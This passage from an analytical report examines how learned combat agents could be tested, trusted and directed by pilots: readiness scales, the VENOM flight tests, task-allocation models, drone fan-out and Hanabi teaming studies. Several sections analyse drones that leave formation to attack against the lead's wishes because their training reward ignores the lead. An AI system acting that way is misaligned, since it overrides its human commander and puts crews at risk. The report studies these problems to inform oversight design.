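| 9 | The system has succeeded in missions for several programmes | The whole community of operators does, including in conditions known to cause errors |

Keeping the trust and readiness scales separate makes mismatches visible. High trust with low readiness is overconfidence, and low trust with high readiness is underconfidence. Front-line pilots were underconfident in Auto GCAS during their first year with it.

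ACE's agents are hard to place on either scale. They flew in a real fighter under run-time assurance, which suggests level 7 on the readiness scale, but they had perfect information, and level 7 requires realistic inputs. On the trust scale, the test pilots' approval fits level 3 or 4, because higher levels depend on the operators who would use the system.

The scales would need changes before an air force could use them for combat. They require tests in abnormal conditions but not against an opponent trying to make the system fail, which is understandable for a spacecraft docking with a satellite. The definition of readiness level 7 also repeats the wording of level 3 on how mature the code should be, apparently by mistake. Universal acceptance, the top of the trust scale, describes only operators' attitudes, and they could all accept an agent whose main weakness no one has found yet.

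### VENOM and Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements

The next stage of testing uses ordinary F-16s. The Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model, or VENOM, adds a kit that lets an agent operate the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports a fleet of six aircraft at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. King (2026), in *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*, reports that the aircraft began airworthiness flights in June 2026 and that an agent first controlled one in July. The test pilot took off, handed control to the agent, and took it back to land.

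These aircraft serve DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which has received over $132 million. Its agents will have to use the same sensors and communications as the rest of the fleet and make decisions with the same incomplete information as pilots. DARPA's *AIR* lists uncertainty about the enemy and deception among the problems that earlier research avoided.

Valpiani described a sequence much like a pilot's training. The agents will start with dogfights and move on to one-against-one fights at increasing distances, then two against two and finally four against four. New pilots may take one or two years to become proficient at four-against-four fights. Fights with wingmen also require agents to divide up targets, communicate and keep clear of teammates, none of which the one-against-one dogfights of 2023 tested.

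The results published so far show that the kit works and that an agent can control the aircraft. They include no win rates, disengagement counts or comparisons with simulation. Valpiani said in the announcement of the July flight that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in war and how far people could trust it (DARPA, 2026).

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *STR moves forward on DARPA AIR job to develop artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that one contractor's work on DARPA's AIR programme runs through 2028. DARPA plans to pass the finished agents to the CCA programme, whose first aircraft should enter service around the end of the decade. If both dates hold, the Air Force will have only a year or two to test the agents in aircraft that have no pilot on board to switch them off.

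## Ways of dividing tasks between people and machines

Test results can show what an agent does well, but an air force has to decide which tasks to give it. Researchers have proposed methods for this since 1951 but have not agreed on one. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) still lists role allocation among the field's key challenges.

The methods are easiest to compare when applied to the same mission. Suppose a crewed fighter and two drones have to find an enemy aircraft, identify it and shoot it down. One drone, the scout, flies ahead with its radar on. The other, the shooter, carries missiles and keeps its radar off to avoid detection. The pilot follows some way behind.

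### Fitts's list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that compared people with the machines of the day. de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint its 11 statements. In shortened form, they are:

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying force precisely |
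| Recognising patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal and recalling what is relevant | Deduction, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgement | |

In the example mission, the drones would fly, scan and aim, while the pilot would identify the contact and decide whether to attack. DARPA proposed much the same division for ACE. Some entries in Fitts's list are now outdated, since a drone's radar will detect an aircraft long before a pilot's eyes do. Fitts and his co-authors expected this, warning that they could not foresee future machines.

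Critics object that the list ignores tasks that both sides do well and tasks that neither does well, such as, perhaps, identifying a distant aircraft through heavy jamming. Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected the whole approach. They argued that giving a machine one piece of human work always changes the rest. If the scout does the searching, the pilot no longer has to scan the sky but must keep track of where the scout has looked and whether its radar is working.

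De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a theory that explains which tasks designers automate. Many of its users make a stronger claim, treating it as a guide to what designers should automate.

Some experimental evidence supports using Fitts' list as a guide. In *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025), 26 people worked with a robot arm to grind simulated damage off a surface. When the person guided the tool and the robot pressed down, as the list recommends, they did less harm to the undamaged surface than when the roles were reversed. People also felt much less autonomous when the robot controlled the tool's position than when it controlled the force. Grinding is very different from air combat, but a pilot may similarly mind giving up the choice of target more than giving up the stick.

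### Levels and stages of automation

Fitts's list gives each task to one side or the other. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels in between. These are six of them, applied to the missile shot:

| Level | What happens when the shooter is in a position to fire |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | The pilot does everything without the computer's help |
| 4 | The computer recommends a shot |
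| 5 | The computer fires if the pilot approves |
| 6 | The computer fires unless the pilot vetoes the shot within a set time |
| 7 | The computer fires, then informs the pilot |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and ignores the pilot |

The CCA prototypes are roughly at level 5, because a human operator has to approve any weapon release. At level 6, the drone fires unless the operator vetoes the release within a set time, such as ten seconds. If the pilot is too busy dodging a missile to respond, a level 5 drone holds its fire, but a level 6 drone shoots.

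A single level of automation cannot describe the whole mission, since the scout might search without supervision while the shooter waits for permission. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages, each with its own level. On this mission, the stages are gathering information by scanning with the drones, analysing the radar returns to estimate what the contact is, deciding whether to shoot, and acting by firing and guiding the missile.

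*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) recommends that designers automate information gathering and analysis heavily if they need to, but decisions only moderately unless the software is perfectly reliable. Its main evidence is an experiment by Rovira and colleagues, in which people chose which friendly unit should engage the most dangerous enemy in a simulated ground battle. A computer aid either listed the possible pairings with facts such as distances, or recommended pairings as a ranked list, the three best options or the single best one. The recommendations were right 80% or 60% of the time.

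Recommendations improved people's accuracy more than plain information did when the aid was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation but not with plain information. The drop was larger with the more reliable aid, probably because its errors were so rare that people stopped checking.

For the pilot, this favours a display of the contact's speed, its radar emissions and whether it answered an identification signal over one that labels it "hostile". Such a label is hard to assign to a single stage. It looks like analysis, but in an earlier air-defence experiment Crocoll and Coury counted a recommended identification as decision automation, and found that wrong ones did more harm than wrong status information. A drone that labels a contact hostile has already made most of the decision to shoot, even if the pilot presses the button, which puts the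 pilot in a similar position to the Patriot crews of 2003.

### Delegation by named plays

In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller proposes directing drones the way a flight lead directs a human wingman, using a "playbook" like a sports team's. The lead names a tactic that both have practised and adds whatever details matter that day, rather than setting a level of automation.

In Miller's prototype for combat drones, the operator could select "airfield denial" and then enter a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. Planning software worked out the rest. The operator could create a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, or specify the mission in much more detail. Miller lists five ways to delegate, which on the example mission might be:

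| What the pilot specifies | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A goal | Destroy that aircraft |
| A plan | Scout goes ahead, shooter stays to the left and fires on my call |
| Something to avoid | Do not cross the border |
| Something to include | Get an infrared image before asking to shoot |
| A policy for trade-offs | Risk the scout before the shooter |

Like a human wingman, the subordinate has to report any instruction it cannot carry out. Miller's planner could do this for problems it could detect by calculation, such as a target beyond the aircraft's fuel range. A learned policy produces an action even when the task has become impossible, so designers would need separate software to detect this and alert the pilot.

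Plays would suit agents built like PHANG-MAN, which used a selector to switch between separately trained policies. A pilot calling plays would do a similar job to the selector, though perhaps once a minute instead of ten times a second.

The playbook method depends on the pilot and the software understanding a play in the same way. A human pilot who is already airborne knows to skip the take-off in an airfield-denial plan, but Miller notes that a playbook for use in flight would still have to handle this case. A playbook also doesn't help much when the enemy does something that nobody wrote a play for.

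### Passing control back and forth

Suppose the scout cannot identify a contact and asks the pilot, who is busy evading a missile. If the scout waits for an answer, the shooter may fly into the enemy's range expecting support that never comes. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe point out that, in teams generally, an agent waiting for a person's answer can disrupt its teammates.

Their subject is adjustable autonomy, in which an agent changes how much it decides for itself and passes decisions to a person at key moments. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri and colleagues criticise designs that hand over a decision once and have no plan for what happens next. They propose a sequence of steps that can also change the team's timetable. For the scout, it might be:

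1. Ask the pilot, and wait eight seconds for an answer.
2. If there is none, have the shooter delay its approach by 30 seconds, and ask again.
3. If there is still none, treat the contact as unidentified and turn away.

The delay may lose the target, but it gives the pilot time to answer without leaving the shooter exposed.

Either the person or the software can decide when control passes from one to the other. According to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, software that takes over by itself may surprise the person, but leaving the decision to the person adds to their workload.

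They also report an experiment in which people supervised a drone and a ground robot while answering messages and watching a map for changes. Software took over identifying targets either at a fixed point or only if the person was noticing fewer than half of the changes. Both arrangements reduced workload and helped people notice more changes than they did unaided. People noticed the most changes when the takeover depended on their performance.

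Software that takes over tasks based on measured performance might react too late in air combat. The measurement takes between tens of seconds and many minutes, and many dogfights would be over by then. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo advise that the software should at first ask permission to take over, or announce that it will do so unless the person objects. They make an exception for emergency safety responses, which would include Auto GCAS.

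### What each member needs from the others

In most of these methods, the designer begins by deciding who does each task. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, start instead from interdependence, meaning what the members of a team need from one another. They call their approach coactive design. The designer goes through the mission and writes down what each task requires from the members who are not doing it:

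| Task | Who does it | What the others have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the target | Scout | The pilot keeps track of which areas it has searched |
| Identify it | Pilot | The scout keeps following the contact and sends its sensor data, with their likely error |
| Shoot it down | Shooter | The pilot approves the shot, and the scout tracks the target to help guide the missile |
| Leave | All three | Each allows for the others' turns and stays clear |

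Much of the work in the right-hand column would not exist if one pilot did everything alone. A lone pilot knows which areas they have searched and does not need to send themselves sensor data. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation can create new coordination demands for the operator, but their model does not include a comparable list of these demands for designers.

In later work, Johnson and colleagues asked whether teammates can observe, predict and redirect one another. Prediction is the hardest of the three with learned agents. One Have Remy agent evaded missiles by pushing into a wide outside turn. If the shooter does the same, a pilot who expects an ordinary turn may steer into its path.

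Coactive design does not identify the best division of tasks, and the analysis it requires grows quickly with team size. A pilot and two drones form three pairs that may need to coordinate, while a pilot and eight drones form 36.

### Allocation by expected performance

Another approach is to give each task to whoever is likely to do it better, after subtracting the cost of handing it over. Let M be the pilot's chance of success, A the agent's, and h the amount by which a handover lowers the chance of success, for instance because time or information is lost. A pilot who has the task should hand it over if

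A − h > M

The following figures are invented for illustration, with h set at 5 percentage points and no penalty when drones pass tasks to each other.

| Task | Pilot's chance of success | Drones' chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find | 50% | 85% |
| Identify | 90% | 80% |
| Shoot | 60% | 75% |

If the tasks are assigned one at a time, the scout should search. The pilot should identify the contact, because 90 − 5 = 85% is better than the drones' 80%. The shooter should then fire, because 75 − 5 = 70% is better than the pilot's 60%. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all three tasks succeed is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.70 = 50.6%.

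Leaving everything to the drones gives 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 51.0%, which is slightly better. Each choice was right by itself, but bringing in the pilot for the middle task created two handovers, which together lowered the result more than the pilot's better judgement raised it. Designers therefore need to compare whole sequences of tasks.

The consequences of each kind of failure also matter. A failed search loses an opportunity, while a wrong identification may kill a friendly crew. In this example, the drones get 20% of identifications wrong and the pilot gets 15% wrong, even after the handover. Most air forces would accept a mission success rate 0.4 percentage points lower to reduce wrong identifications by that much.

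In the air, the pilot must act on an estimate of A, which may be wrong. With these figures, the pilot should hand over the shot only if the shooter's chance of success is above 60 + 5 = 65%. Suppose the pilot has seen the shooter do badly in an exercise and estimates its chance of success at 60%. The pilot then keeps the shot, and the mission's chance of success drops from 50.6% to 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.60 = 43.4%.

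Overestimating the drone can be worse. If jamming has cut the shooter's real chance to 50% but the pilot still believes it is 75%, the pilot hands over a shot with a 45% chance of success. The mission then succeeds 32.5% of the time, compared with 43.4% if the pilot had taken the shot. Good calibration is particularly valuable when conditions change, because estimates based on past performance are then most likely to be wrong.

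### How many drones one pilot can manage

The handover cost above does not include the attention that each drone takes from the pilot's other work. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate how many robots one person can manage, a number they call fan-out. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with it. Each robot takes up the interaction time once per cycle, so

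fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of an operator's attention, the fan-out (the number of such drones one operator can manage) is 60 / 15 + 1 = 5. If it can work alone for only 20 seconds, the fan-out falls to 20 / 15 + 1 ≈ 2.3.

These figures assume that the pilot does nothing except manage drones. A pilot who spends half their attention on flying and fighting could manage only half as many, which is 2.5 in the easier case and 1.2 in the harder one. With 15 seconds of interaction each time, the ratios of three to eight drones per fighter that Trevithick mentions would require the following neglect times:

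| Drones per pilot | Neglect time needed if the pilot only manages drones | Neglect time needed if half the pilot's attention is free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 30 seconds | 75 seconds |
| 5 | 60 seconds | 135 seconds |
| 8 | 105 seconds | 225 seconds |

A pilot with eight drones would have to leave each one unattended for nearly four minutes at a time. That is plausible on the way to the target area, but much less plausible in a missile fight where a person has to approve every shot.

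Drones with different jobs also need different amounts of attention. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used neglect tolerance to work out which mixed teams one person could manage. On the example mission, if each drone needs 15 seconds of attention at a time, and the scout can then work alone for 20 seconds and the shooter for 60, they take up 15/35 = 43% and 15/75 = 20% of the pilot's time, leaving 37% for everything else.

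Experiments with simulated robots have found higher limits on how many robots one person can control. *Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, describes how to measure this limit, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that their users' results on a search task levelled off at about eight robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites a range of eight to twelve. But Olsen and Wood thought the limit depended heavily on the task, and their users were not also flying a fighter aircraft.

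Average workload also doesn't show how long drones wait when several need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person overseeing ten robot arms would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, but cautions that the estimate puts no upper limit on how many alerts can coincide or how long a robot might wait. In combat, alerts are likely to coincide because one enemy attack can threaten every drone. If five drones each need 15 seconds of one operator's attention at once, the last waits a minute, during which a missile may reach it.

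Poor calibration reduces fan-out too. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can, and finds that two older models overestimated how many robots people could manage. If a drone can work alone for 60 seconds but a wary pilot checks it every 20, the pilot can handle 2.3 drones instead of 5. If a drone can work alone for only 20 seconds but an overconfident pilot leaves it for 60, the pilot appears to be managing five drones, but each performs below standard for 40 of every 75 seconds.

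An operator can control many more drones by giving one command to several at once. If a single play directs a pair, and the pair can work alone for 60 seconds, an operator who spends the same 15 seconds on each pair can manage five pairs, or ten drones. The drones in each pair must then coordinate without the operator's help.

### Control from the cockpit

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned at a conference on 1 December 2026 that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". Trevithick reports that Cropsey compared a good interface to a phone's, which is complex inside but simple to use, and argued that a pilot's decisions about where to point and what to shoot need to be largely intuitive.

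This fits Olsen and Goodrich's observation that people usually spend more effort thinking about a robot than operating its controls. A faster touchscreen would save the pilot a second or two. Software that reliably reduced twenty radar contacts to the two that mattered could save far more time. But it would then be doing much of the analysis, with the risks that Rovira and colleagues found when such software goes further and recommends a choice.

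Developers have mostly worked on tablet-like touchscreens, such as the one an F-22 pilot used to command an MQ-20 in October 2025. *Autonodyne’s Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo* (Singsit, 2026) reports a similar demonstration at Edwards Air Force Base with an F-35, using a datalink that reached beyond the line of sight. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes the pilot in the October 2026 test as a "quarterback", a role closer to giving orders than to steering.

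The choice of fighter will affect how many drones a crew can manage. The F-22 has one seat, so its pilot has to direct the drones while flying. D'Urso reports that the Air Force is also considering the F-15E, which has a second crew member who could give the drones more attention. The Air Force, Navy and Marines want their operators to pass control of drones to one another in flight, which could relieve an overloaded pilot but would add handovers.

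The pilot in the October 2026 flight directed only one drone, so the flight could not show how many drones one pilot can direct. Olsen and Goodrich's most direct method of finding that limit is to keep adding robots until the team's results stop improving, which takes many trials at each number. Cropsey wants the Air Force to do this kind of trial and error in simulation before it puts crews at risk.

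## The machine as wingman

A pilot who leaves a drone alone for a minute at a time needs to know roughly what it will do in that minute. Human wingmen are fairly easy to predict because they trained under the same procedures as the pilots they follow. Most learned combat agents have instead trained against opponents or beside copies of themselves. In laboratory games, people have often found partners trained in these ways hard to predict, although some newer training methods have produced better ones.

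### What the job requires

Vicars's four tasks and the Air Force's procedures add up to five requirements. A good wingman keeps the assigned position, supports the lead, reports problems, obeys, and departs from the plan only when the lead would want it. Testers could record each of these:

| Requirement | What testers could record |
| --- | --- |
| Keep position | Time spent out of position without permission |
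| Support the lead | Attacks on the lead from a direction the wingman was covering |
| Report | Faults, losses of sight and impossible orders that the lead hears about in time |
| Obey | Orders carried out, including orders to break off an attack |
| Depart from the plan only when the lead would want it | Departures the lead would have refused, and chances the lead would have wanted taken |

Knowing when to depart from the plan is the hardest. A lead with an unseen enemy behind them would want the wingman to leave position and attack it. The same lead would usually not want the wingman to chase an enemy that was flying away. Suppose a departure gains B if the lead would have approved of it and costs D if not, and q is the chance that the lead would approve. If there is no time to ask, the wingman should depart when

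q > D / (B + D)

If an unwanted departure does four times as much harm as a welcome one does good, the wingman should be at least 80% sure.

An experienced wingman can estimate q from many briefings, flights and debriefings with the same people, but a learned agent has no such estimate unless its designers train it to make one.

### Why winning duels does not show this

An agent can win every duel without meeting any of the five requirements, because a duel has no lead to follow, no position to hold and nobody to report to.

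Skill in duels can make an agent a worse wingman. Suppose an agent's reward for a kill equals its penalty for being shot down, so it attacks whenever its chance of winning is above 50%. If it wins 40% of head-on passes, it will stay in formation when an enemy appears ahead, but if better training raises this to 90%, it will leave its lead to attack every time. This happens because its reward does not count what happens to the lead.

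Training in pairs does not necessarily solve this. Dantas and colleagues tested two set-ups, and neither trained an agent to follow a person. In one, the learned agent led a wingman that followed rules written by experts. In the other, both aircraft ran the same learned policy and shared the same picture of the fight.

### Conventions a pilot does not share

Partners who train together develop conventions, which are signals or habits that work because both sides use them. In self-play, both partners are copies of one agent, so a convention can be arbitrary and still work.

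Two drones trained together might need a signal for "I am about to attack". Dipping the left wing works as well as dipping the right if both drones use the same signal, so each training run might settle on either. Two agents from separate runs would then agree on one such signal half the time, and on all of ten signals about once in a thousand. A pilot, like an agent from another run, may not share a drone's conventions, because pilots have their own.

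The card game Hanabi is a common test of this problem. Players cooperate to build five coloured piles of cards in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They can see their partner's cards but not their own. They may communicate only through a limited number of hints, each identifying all the cards of one colour or number in the partner's hand. Good players therefore infer a lot from why their partner gave a particular hint.

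*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that learned agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero when paired with each other. These agents were competent at the game, since some learned agents of that period averaged over 22 points with copies of themselves.

### The Hanabi experiment of 2021

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) tested how people felt about AI partners. Most of the researchers worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre, and two came from a US Air Force AI unit.

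Each of 29 people played three games with SmartBot, the best rule-based agent available, and three with a learned agent called Other-Play. They did not know which was which, and the order varied. Other-Play's training was meant to prevent arbitrary conventions and prepare it for unfamiliar partners, so the researchers expected it to score higher and players to prefer it.

Scores did not differ significantly between the two agents, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They said they trusted it more, understood it better and found it more reliable. Of the eight direct comparisons, only the one on mental workload showed no clear preference.

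Some people preferred the partner they did worse with. Three participants scored 24 in at least one game with Other-Play. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, but 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the questionnaire allowed. One participant complained after Other-Play ignored several hints: "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

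The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play's teamwork much lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is harder with a partner whose moves do not fit the usual patterns. Fighter pilots would presumably have the same problem, because their training makes many situations familiar to them.

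### Whether the result still holds

The preference for SmartBot largely disappeared in a bigger experiment by the same group. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play Hanabi with a range of agents. People rated SmartBot and Other-Play about equally. They rated some learned agents above the rule-based ones, especially agents trained with off-belief learning, a method that discourages an agent from reading hidden meanings into its partner's moves. The team's score again only weakly predicted which partner people liked.

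*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) did find that people rated a rule-based agent as much more cooperative than a learned one. In the study, 94 students played two games of Hanabi with each of three partners, then rated how cooperative each had seemed on a scale from 1 to 6. Human partners averaged 4.1, the rule-based agent 3.7 and the learned agent 2.4. But the learned agent had trained only with the rule-based agent, and agents trained with a single partner tend to make more mistakes with anyone else. Its low rating may reflect those mistakes as much as its unfamiliar style of play.

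The choice of training partner also mattered in a herding game. bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies*, paired 62 students with one of three agents to round up virtual cattle. The agents steered the same way and differed only in how they chose which animal to chase. The rule-based agent, whose rules came from watching people, behaved most like a person. The agent trained through self-play behaved least like a person, and the one trained beside the rule-based agent fell in between. The two learned agents had the same reward function, so the more human-like training partner seems to have made the difference.

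People adjusted to all three agents, and their own routes hardly differed. A human-like partner is not necessarily a good one, and bin Kamruddin and colleagues did not ask which partner people preferred.

Other recent studies are more encouraging for learned agents. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), which collected data from 119 people, a learned agent that adapted to its partner's strategy scored higher than two other learned agents, and people trusted it more than they trusted one of those two. In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), people under heavy workload rated the smoothness of teamwork at 3.07 with an agent that had learned from users' behaviour, and at 2.81 and 2.67 with the two alternatives.

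*Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) reports that an agent built to influence its teammates' behaviour improved scores with real people in some tasks that needed close coordination. In a wingman, this influence might both help and cause problems, because steering the team is the flight lead's job.

The 2021 study therefore no longer supports a general claim that people prefer rule-based partners. Its other finding, that a good score does not make people want an agent as a partner, has held up better. All of these experiments used games or laboratory tasks in which nobody could get hurt. Hanabi players are also equals, so the game does not test whether an agent follows a lead.

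Designers can also train an agent to copy pilots. Dantas and colleagues did this for the pop-up attack, in which an aircraft climbs from low altitude, rolls and dives at a target on the ground. They used 30 recordings of one Brazilian pilot in an F-16 simulator. Their best network accounted for 97% of the variation in the pilot's commands when given full data on the aircraft's motion, but only 67% when given just basic instrument readings. A drone that flies like the squadron's pilots should be easier for them to anticipate. However, copying works only for manoeuvres that somebody has recorded, and matching a pilot's commands is easier than flying the whole attack.

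### What former officers want from an autonomous teammate

*Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey on autonomous teammates, answered by 12 employees of the research company Sonalysts. All had military backgrounds and experience of command and control. They rated statements about what such a teammate "must be able to" do, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

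| An autonomous teammate must be able to | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Tell teammates about progress and changes | 4.67 |
| Accept guidance as conditions and priorities change | 4.50 |
| Keep to a chain of command | 4.25 |
| Monitor and report its own status accurately | 4.25 |
| Warn teammates when it is likely to fail | 4.25 |
| Monitor the situation and respond proactively | 4.00 |

These ratings fit the traditional idea of a wingman, with reporting and obedience slightly ahead of initiative. But the differences are tiny. With 12 people, the gap between 4.50 and 4.25 is three points in total, and one person could produce it by changing an answer from 5 to 2. The respondents also had little or no experience with autonomous agents, and the survey was about a simulated environment for research, not drones in combat.

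In their written answers, two respondents said that erratic or apparently wrong actions would damage their trust, and one said that surprise would. The most controversial statement was that people and machines should be able to swap roles. Disagreement was the most common answer, but every option from strong disagreement to strong agreement received at least one response.

### Measuring comfort in formation

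A drone can obey every order and still be unpleasant to fly beside. *Loyal Wingman Assessment* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2024) proposes five ways to measure this, based on research into robots that move among people.

Three of the measures concern naturalness. They are the drone's squared speed, squared acceleration and squared jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), each averaged over a flight. Testers would compare these averages with typical values for human pilots in the same type of aircraft.

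The other two measures concern comfort. One is the smallest distance between the drone and the crewed aircraft. The other is a count of collision risk, which goes up by one at each time step when the two aircraft are within 0.5 nautical miles of each other or would meet within a critical time at their current closing speed.

The researchers planned to test the measures on military pilots, who would fly simulated patrols with a drone and then fill in questionnaires. The measures are still only a proposal, since the paper contains no results from pilots and the 2026 summary of the same group's research does not mention such a trial.

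These measures would probably need changes anyway. Half a nautical mile is about 3,000 feet, and fighter pilots often fly closer than that on purpose, so a drone holding the position its lead assigned could record a very high risk count. Averages can also hide the moments that pilots would remember. In a ten-minute flight, one second at 8 g adds about as much to the average squared acceleration as a constant third of a g, which a pilot would barely notice.

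The comfort measures also don't penalize a drone for being too far from its lead, so one that left to attack an enemy would score very well on both. Testers would also need to measure how long the drone spent outside its assigned position.

### Earning trust by flying together

Lieutenant Commander Mark Jbeily, a Navy fighter tactics instructor, wants naval aviators to be able to trust drone wingmen as much as human ones. According to TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, that trust has to come from flying with the drones.

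In TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don’t Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge*, Marines acknowledged that they were still working on a more basic problem, how to keep the drones from colliding with crewed aircraft. The article pointed out that if this is hard in tests, it will be harder in more complex missions. The collision risk also makes Jbeily's advice difficult to follow, because pilots can learn little about how a drone flies in formation if they have to stay well away from it.

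*Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* (Hodges) describes a training event in Florida at which an F-16C pilot and an F-15E pilot each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones. FlightGlobal reports that Valkyries have also flown with Marine F-35Bs, and that Australia paired a Ghost Bat with Super Hornet fighters in December 2025. The US Navy has been developing tactics for F-35s and drones in a simulator, according to Naval Aviation News' *F-35 Pilots, Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft Hone Tactics in Joint Simulation Environment* (2026).

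Pilots can get to know a fleet of drones faster than a squadron of people, because drones that run the same frozen policy should behave alike, so what a pilot learns about one applies to all of them. But an update can change all of them at once. A pilot who has flown fifty times with the old version may have habits that are wrong for the new one, and could be worse off than a pilot who never learned to rely on the old version. Squadrons would need to know what had changed, and would probably need to fly practice missions before trusting the new version in combat.

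### Should a wingman be surprising?

People disagree about how predictable a drone wingman should be. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute think tank, argued in a 2022 report that how well drones team with people will matter more than their weapons and sensors. Pilots have to be able to depend on the drones and keep control of them in a chaotic battle.

The opposing argument is that drones are most useful when they do what crewed aircraft would not. Large numbers of cheap drones could allow new tactics that create dilemmas for an enemy, as TWZ noted in its article on the Marines. An air force can also send expendable drones to take risks that no pilot would accept. Penney partly agrees. The same report suggested using drones as decoys and said that they would help a force absorb losses, according to *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* (Losey,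 2022).

Suppose a drone is covering its lead from behind when an enemy fighter appears ahead. The drone breaks formation and attacks head-on, perhaps because its training rewarded such attacks. Let destroying the enemy be worth 1 and losing the drone cost 0.25, and give the drone a 70% chance of winning. Considering only these two aircraft, the attack is worth

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.625

This supports the case for boldness. With so cheap a drone, the attack would be worthwhile at any chance of winning above 20%.

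However, the lead now has nobody covering them. If losing the lead's aircraft and its pilot would cost 10, each extra percentage point of risk to the lead costs 0.1. A lead who expected the attack can turn away or watch their own tail, so the extra risk might be 2 points. A lead who did not expect it might not notice that the cover has gone, and the risk might rise by 10 points. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on what the lead knows:

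| | Value of the attack |
| --- | --- |
| Ignoring the lead | 0.625 |
| The lead expected it | 0.625 − 0.2 = 0.425 |
| The lead did not expect it | 0.625 − 1.0 = −0.375 |

Making the drone cheaper or more skilful does not make the unexpected attack worthwhile. Even with a drone that cost nothing and always won, the attack would only break even, gaining 1 for the enemy aircraft and losing 1 in extra risk to the lead. The expendability argument justifies risking the drone but does not address the risk to the lead.

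The drone's price also understates the loss if the lead still needs the drone, because a wingman lost in the first minute cannot help in the tenth. If the drone would otherwise go on to destroy 0.6 enemy aircraft on average, its loss is equivalent to 0.85 enemy aircraft instead of 0.25, and the attack needs a 46% chance of winning instead of 20% to be worthwhile.

The break from formation is itself dangerous. If both aircraft are flying at 800 feet per second, 1,000 feet apart, a drone that turns 30 degrees towards the lead's side will cross the lead's path about 2.5 seconds later. Run-time assurance could block the turn if a collision was likely, but it could not determine whether the lead still needed cover. Even if the attack succeeded, the lead might trust the drone less. Siu and colleagues' 2025 experiment suggests that moves that look irrational particularly damage trust, and a wary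 pilot can manage fewer drones.

An attack the lead expects may still surprise the enemy, which removes much of the conflict between surprise and predictability. The lead could brief the head-on attack as a named play and allow the drone to use it under certain conditions, such as when another aircraft is covering the lead. The permission would have to come in advance, because a head-on gun pass lasts only a couple of seconds. A decoy similarly takes extreme risks, but the lead knows where it is going and why.

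But the most valuable learned tactics may be ones that no pilot would have thought to brief, and a drone restricted to named plays cannot use them until someone has noticed them in simulation and taught them to the squadron. The enemy will also adapt to these tactics. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, Banger was surviving the first head-on passes by the fifth fight, although the agent still won. A tactic that depends on surprise may therefore work only a few times, while the lead needs a reliable wingman on every flight.

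The case for predictability is weaker when no crewed aircraft are nearby. If a group of drones is fighting 50 miles ahead of the nearest pilot, an unplanned attack does not leave anyone without cover or cross anyone's path. The pilot still needs to know whether the drones will come back with enough fuel and missiles for the next task, but has much less reason to care how they fly until then.

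## The machine in command

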